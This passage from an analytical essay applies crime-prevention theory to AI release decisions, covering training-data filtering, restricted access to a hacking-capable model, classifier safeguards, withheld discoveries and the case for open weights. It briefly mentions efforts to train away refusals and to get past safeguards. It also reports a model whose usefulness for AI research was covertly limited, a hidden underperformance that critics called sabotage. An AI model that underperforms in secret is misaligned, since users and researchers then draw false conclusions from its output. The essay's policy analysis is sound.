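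CRAVED can help with those first two quantities, because a capability that is easier to get and use may bring in more attackers, and one whose results are easier to sell may lead each attacker to try more often. Murray and colleagues also describe another team's formula, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. How attractive a capability is to misuse belongs in the second term, while the companies' thresholds deal mostly with the first and third.

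But CRAVED cannot supply the number for that middle term. Scam text's total of 14 does not mean that offenders are 40 percent more likely to choose it than a capability with a total of 10. At best, experts could use the six attributes as a checklist when they estimate how many people will misuse a model.

Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and recorded losses hardly change, the modellers know to revise it. The claim that fraudsters prefer scam text to voice cloning is harder to check, because fraud agencies rarely record whether the offender used AI.

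## From a ranking to a release decision

Scam text came first in the fraudster's ranking, but a developer that withheld it would prevent very little fraud, because free models already write scam letters well enough. A high score means only that offenders will probably want a capability. Before withholding it, a developer also needs to know how much harm offenders would do with it, what they could use instead, and what honest users would lose.

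The separate attribute scores help more than the total in choosing a measure. Mass music generation scores 3 for "disposable" because streaming services pay royalties on the tracks, and the services can restrict those payments whatever the developer does. Finding software flaws scores only 1 for "available" because few models are good at it, so a developer with one of those models can still reduce misuse by restricting it.

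### Effort, risk and reward

Three of the five groups of situational techniques correspond to choices about release.

| Aim | Example from theft | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase effort | Cigarettes behind a counter | Limit a capability to approved users | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data beforehand |
| Increase risk | Marked car parts | Check identities and keep logs | Investigate the crime itself |
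| Reduce reward | Security-coded car radios | Cancel stolen accounts | Fix whatever offenders would attack |

Identity checks let an offender in but make him easier to trace. They are weak against stolen accounts, where the identity belongs to somebody else, and logs reduce honest customers' privacy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

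Clarke suggests that governments could require manufacturers to design products so that owners can add a security upgrade later if needed. Developers can already upgrade a hosted model after release, but they can't impose an upgrade on an open-weight model because people can ignore it.

### Coded radios and ink tags

*Benefit denial* makes a stolen item useless to the thief. For example, a security-coded radio will not work in another car without its code, and an ink tag stains the garment if a shoplifter forces it off. The evidence on coded radios is mixed. Clarke cites German and Australian figures suggesting that they reduced theft, and a British study in which thieves avoided them, but also reports that some thieves defeated the coding easily.

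The closest equivalent to a coded radio is a stolen AI account that the provider cancels. The equivalent to an ink tag would be a set of weights that lost its useful abilities when someone tried to train away its refusals. Researchers have tried to build something like this, but further training has consistently undone their protections.

Benefit denial can still work when it is applied to the target of the crime. Clarke and Newman note that few thieves looking for cash would break into a public phone that takes only prepaid cards. Similarly, a repaired software flaw is worthless to a hacker, whichever model he uses, and a bank that never accepts a voice as proof of identity gives fraudsters less reason to clone one. These measures work even after a model's weights are public, but somebody other than the developer usually has to carry them out, and that takes time.

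### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer that intends to publish weights can also act before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would be hard to teach that subject later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged every document with two or more terms from a list related to biological threats.

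The strictest version deleted all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final stage to find and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The standard version of the test measured knowledge poorly, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing among four options. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model judged each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their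 general knowledge.

They then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for 10,000 steps. Even harmless training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon disabled a rival method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not affect filtering.

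Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, and think the shortage of good training text may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that an offender could supply the missing knowledge from a search tool. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. The offender could also read the search results himself, which limits how much the model adds. Combining filtering with the scrambling method made the models less likely to use such passages, but no defence survived an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

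The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and a multiple-choice test cannot show whether anyone could do the laboratory work. The result is good evidence that filtering raises the effort required, but much weaker evidence that a leading model would be safe to publish.

Filtering also suits only some capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Of the six ranked capabilities, help with biological weapons depends most on such facts. Writing a scam letter takes the same command of language as writing an honest one, and a model trained on nothing about software flaws would probably be worse at programming. Filtering is therefore most promising for help with biological weapons, which the fraudster does not want but which could do the most harm in other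 hands.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, so the company could not filter out hacking without damaging the product, and it restricted access instead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, from 7 April, the company offered the model to large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in free use.

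Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and a company does gain publicity from calling its own product dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from *exploiting* them, which means working out how to use a known flaw to break in. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. AISI also found it a step up from earlier models.

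The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

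This distinction strengthens the case for restricting the model. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, although a working exploit also helps them confirm that a flaw is real. Attackers need to exploit flaws, so if the largest advance was in exploitation, an immediate general release would have helped attackers more than defenders.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had extra safeguards. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. Participants in a public contest found no general way past the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

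OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

The restriction on Mythos Preview was useful only while attackers had nothing comparable. Anthropic's researchers announced in September that open-weight models with similar capabilities were available, so defenders had a head start of about five months.

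### Keeping a discovery secret

A developer may also have to decide whether to publish something its model has found. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which cryptography was affected, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the American government.

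Their remedy, moving to newer standards, is another case of benefit denial at the target. The newer standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses, so an attack on the old cryptography will be worth much less once everyone has moved. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, so a third could probably do the same. The companies accept this, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a reason to hurry the repairs, but secrecy still helps because every month before the method spreads gives defenders more time.

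Cryptographers normally test one another's claims, and secrecy keeps outsiders from doing so. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about earlier attacks that Anthropic had published, explains that some are very easy to verify, because the discoverer can send out the code and let anyone check that it recovers secret keys. Anyone outside the companies and the officials they have briefed has to take the December findings on trust, so an organisation that must pay to replace its systems cannot judge for itself how urgent the work is.

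### Banning a use

The European Union has gone further with sexualised image editing and banned the tools from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

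The ban also affects general image models. Providers may not place a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This makes safeguards a condition of sale, much as governments did with safety standards for cars.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the result suggests its likely limits. Anonymous websites don't have the European assets or the reputation that give a large social network reason to comply. People can also run an open-weight model at home without using a website.

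The ban could still prevent a good deal of harm, because small obstacles may put off people who make such images as a joke. When people use a capability partly for enjoyment, removing the convenient version may matter more than removing every version.

### The case against withholding

People who favour open release start from *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what offenders could already do with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that listing the harmful uses of an open model proves very little, because people may be able to do the same things with a search engine or ordinary software. They said an assessor should first describe the threat, then establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and only then ask what the model adds and whether the defences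 could adapt. Most of the misuse research they examined did not cover all these steps.

This is a strong argument against treating a CRAVED total as a reason to withhold a capability. By this standard, the laboratory trial that gave novices either AI and the internet or the internet alone made the right comparison, because it measured what AI added. Many demonstrations of models answering alarming requests lack that comparison.

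One difficulty is choosing a baseline. Suppose each new model increases the damage from some crime by 5 percent over the previous model. Each release looks harmless, but after ten of them the damage is about 1.63 times what it was (1.05<sup>10</sup>). OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, though a developer can fairly object to being blamed for what its competitors have already released.

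Another difficulty is that comparisons are often based on whether offenders could already do something, which leaves out how many of them did it. Grok, for example, added almost nothing to what nudification apps could already do, but its convenience appears to have drawn in many more people.

The second argument for openness is that withholding a capability also denies it to defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company started with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in June. That still left out nearly everyone who writes or runs software. A small firm or volunteer programmer outside the scheme may be the last to repair a flaw that attackers will later be able to find. In October, Anthropic responded with a programme that offers three levels of access to security professionals who apply. This helps those who have time to apply and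 can prove who they are.

Restricting a model also deprives researchers of useful capabilities. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, although its tests suggested that the newer one could help design the modified viruses used in gene therapy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had also secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. It reversed the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is worse for researchers than an open refusal because they may mistake it for a real weakness in the model and publish a false result.

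The third argument concerns power. If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who may study them or use them for protection, and on what terms. O'Brien and colleagues, who want safer open models, count wider distribution of power among the benefits of openness. People can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and keep using it after the developer loses interest or changes its prices. Rules against misuse can also protect incumbents. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that advocates warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could in practice restrict open-weight models, including those developed independently.

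This last argument does not depend on the marginal risk being small. Someone could accept that a release will help some criminals and still prefer it to leaving the technology with three or four companies. But the argument is much stronger for a general model than for a specific dangerous ability, since few people's freedom depends on having a model that explains how to make a pathogen.

### Will offenders just switch models?

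Opponents of withholding often add that offenders will use another model. Criminologists have heard this objection for decades. Police and others told Clarke that thieves "have to steal something", and he replied that thieves choose a product for reasons that other products may not satisfy. For example, a joyrider who cannot take a neighbour's sports car is unlikely to settle for an old estate car.

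The evidence from ordinary crime mostly supports Clarke. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational prevention in 2009 and found displacement in only a minority of the cases they examined. About as often, the benefits spread to crimes or places that the measure had not covered. When crime did move to nearby areas, the amount that moved was usually smaller than the amount prevented. Clarke gives an example of benefits spreading in an electronics warehouse, where managers began to count the most stolen goods repeatedly and employees stole fewer of both those goods and the others.

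There is good reason to doubt that this evidence applies to AI. A burglar who finds one street well protected has to travel to another, learn its layout and accept different risks. A fraudster who loses one voice model can download another for free the same evening and keep using the same script and list of victims. The replacement model is also nearly as good, whereas a joyrider would find an old estate car a poor substitute. Evaluators usually look for displacement in neighbouring streets or similar crimes, but an offender's switch to another model may leave no record to count.

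A restriction prevents less misuse when offenders have a good substitute, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a share *s* of the offenders who lose access switch to another model, which is a fraction *q* as effective for them. If misuse is proportional to effectiveness, the restriction prevents a fraction 1 − *sq* of these offenders' misuse. The figures below are invented.

| Restricted capability | Share who switch (*s*) | Quality of substitute (*q*) | Misuse prevented |
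|---|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Software flaws, when only closed models are good | 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Software flaws, after open models catch up | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |

Marginal risk, assessed before a release, depends on the same two quantities, so people who disagree about one usually disagree about the other. The last two rows also suggest why a restriction needs an expiry date. If open models have caught up, the restriction may keep honest users out while preventing very little misuse.

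The share who switch will seldom be 100 percent, even when substitutes are free, partly because of habit and convenience. The forum members in Hughes and colleagues' study who turned to open-weight models found them slower and worse, and some probable Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT when they could have used a Chinese model. But those who do switch may end up running models on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs. A developer that drives away a fraudster it could have watched may therefore prevent little crime and lose the evidence of it.

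### Who pays for the crime

A developer may decide badly even with good estimates of all this, because most of the harm falls on other people. Clarke made this argument about cars, citing an economic analysis of American car theft. The analysis found that most of the cost came from insurance premiums and government spending rather than losses to individual owners. It concluded that the market would not produce enough security and that the government should set standards for every car. Some firms also gain from theft, because victims buy replacements.

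Cloned mobile phones support Clarke's point from the other side. American phone companies were paying for that crime themselves, and they virtually eliminated it.

Suppose a voice-cloning company's customers defraud people of £5 million a year, and the company spends £100,000 on the resulting complaints. An identity check costing £500,000 would prevent 60% of the fraud. The public would save £3 million, but the company would save only about £60,000, so a company that considered only its own finances would not introduce the check.

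If this argument is right, AI companies will act fastest against misuse that hurts them directly. Distillation is the clearest example, and it is one of the few subjects that Fable 5's classifiers covered at launch. Anthropic's stated reason was safety, because a copied model may lack safeguards, but distillation also helps Anthropic's competitors. No classifier covered scam text, which hurts people outside the company. This difference is weak evidence of self-interest, because scam letters are less dangerous than cyberattacks and much harder to tell from honest work.

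Clarke and Newman list other conditions in which manufacturers are slow to act, including when they are scrambling to develop new products and when the remedy is costly or unproven. Both conditions fit AI companies well. But Anthropic delayed the general release of its most capable model, at some cost in sales, even though the harm would have fallen mostly on others. Reputation and the threat of regulation can evidently make a company take some account of harm to strangers.

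Clarke proposed sending the makers of frequently stolen cars notional bills for the public cost of the thefts. An AI company could be billed in the same way, but only if someone knew which model the offender had used, and fraud records seldom include that. The developer of an open-weight model might also have given it away and have no income to pay with.

Some of the benefits of a release also go to people other than the developer. A hospital can run a free model, or a programmer can use one to repair a flaw in widely used software, without paying the developer anything. A developer may therefore release too little as well as too much, and a rule that charged it for every harm while ignoring the benefits would probably end most open releases. Clarke's argument supports giving someone other than the developer a say, but it does not show whether that person should allow less.

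Governments are the obvious candidates, but their intervention can be clumsy. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners.

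A government does not bear all the consequences either. It may care more about keeping a capability from rival states than about the foreign customers who lose it, and it may want hacking tools for its own agencies. Clarke and Newman still thought governments had a right, and perhaps a responsibility, to act where manufacturers would not. They pointed to product safety, where regulators had overcome similar difficulties well enough to make a real difference to people's lives.

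They also thought governments would first need their own small research units. One obstacle they foresaw was getting the private information needed to argue for changing a product. This would be a serious problem with AI, because the best records of misuse belong to the companies whose releases the government would be judging.
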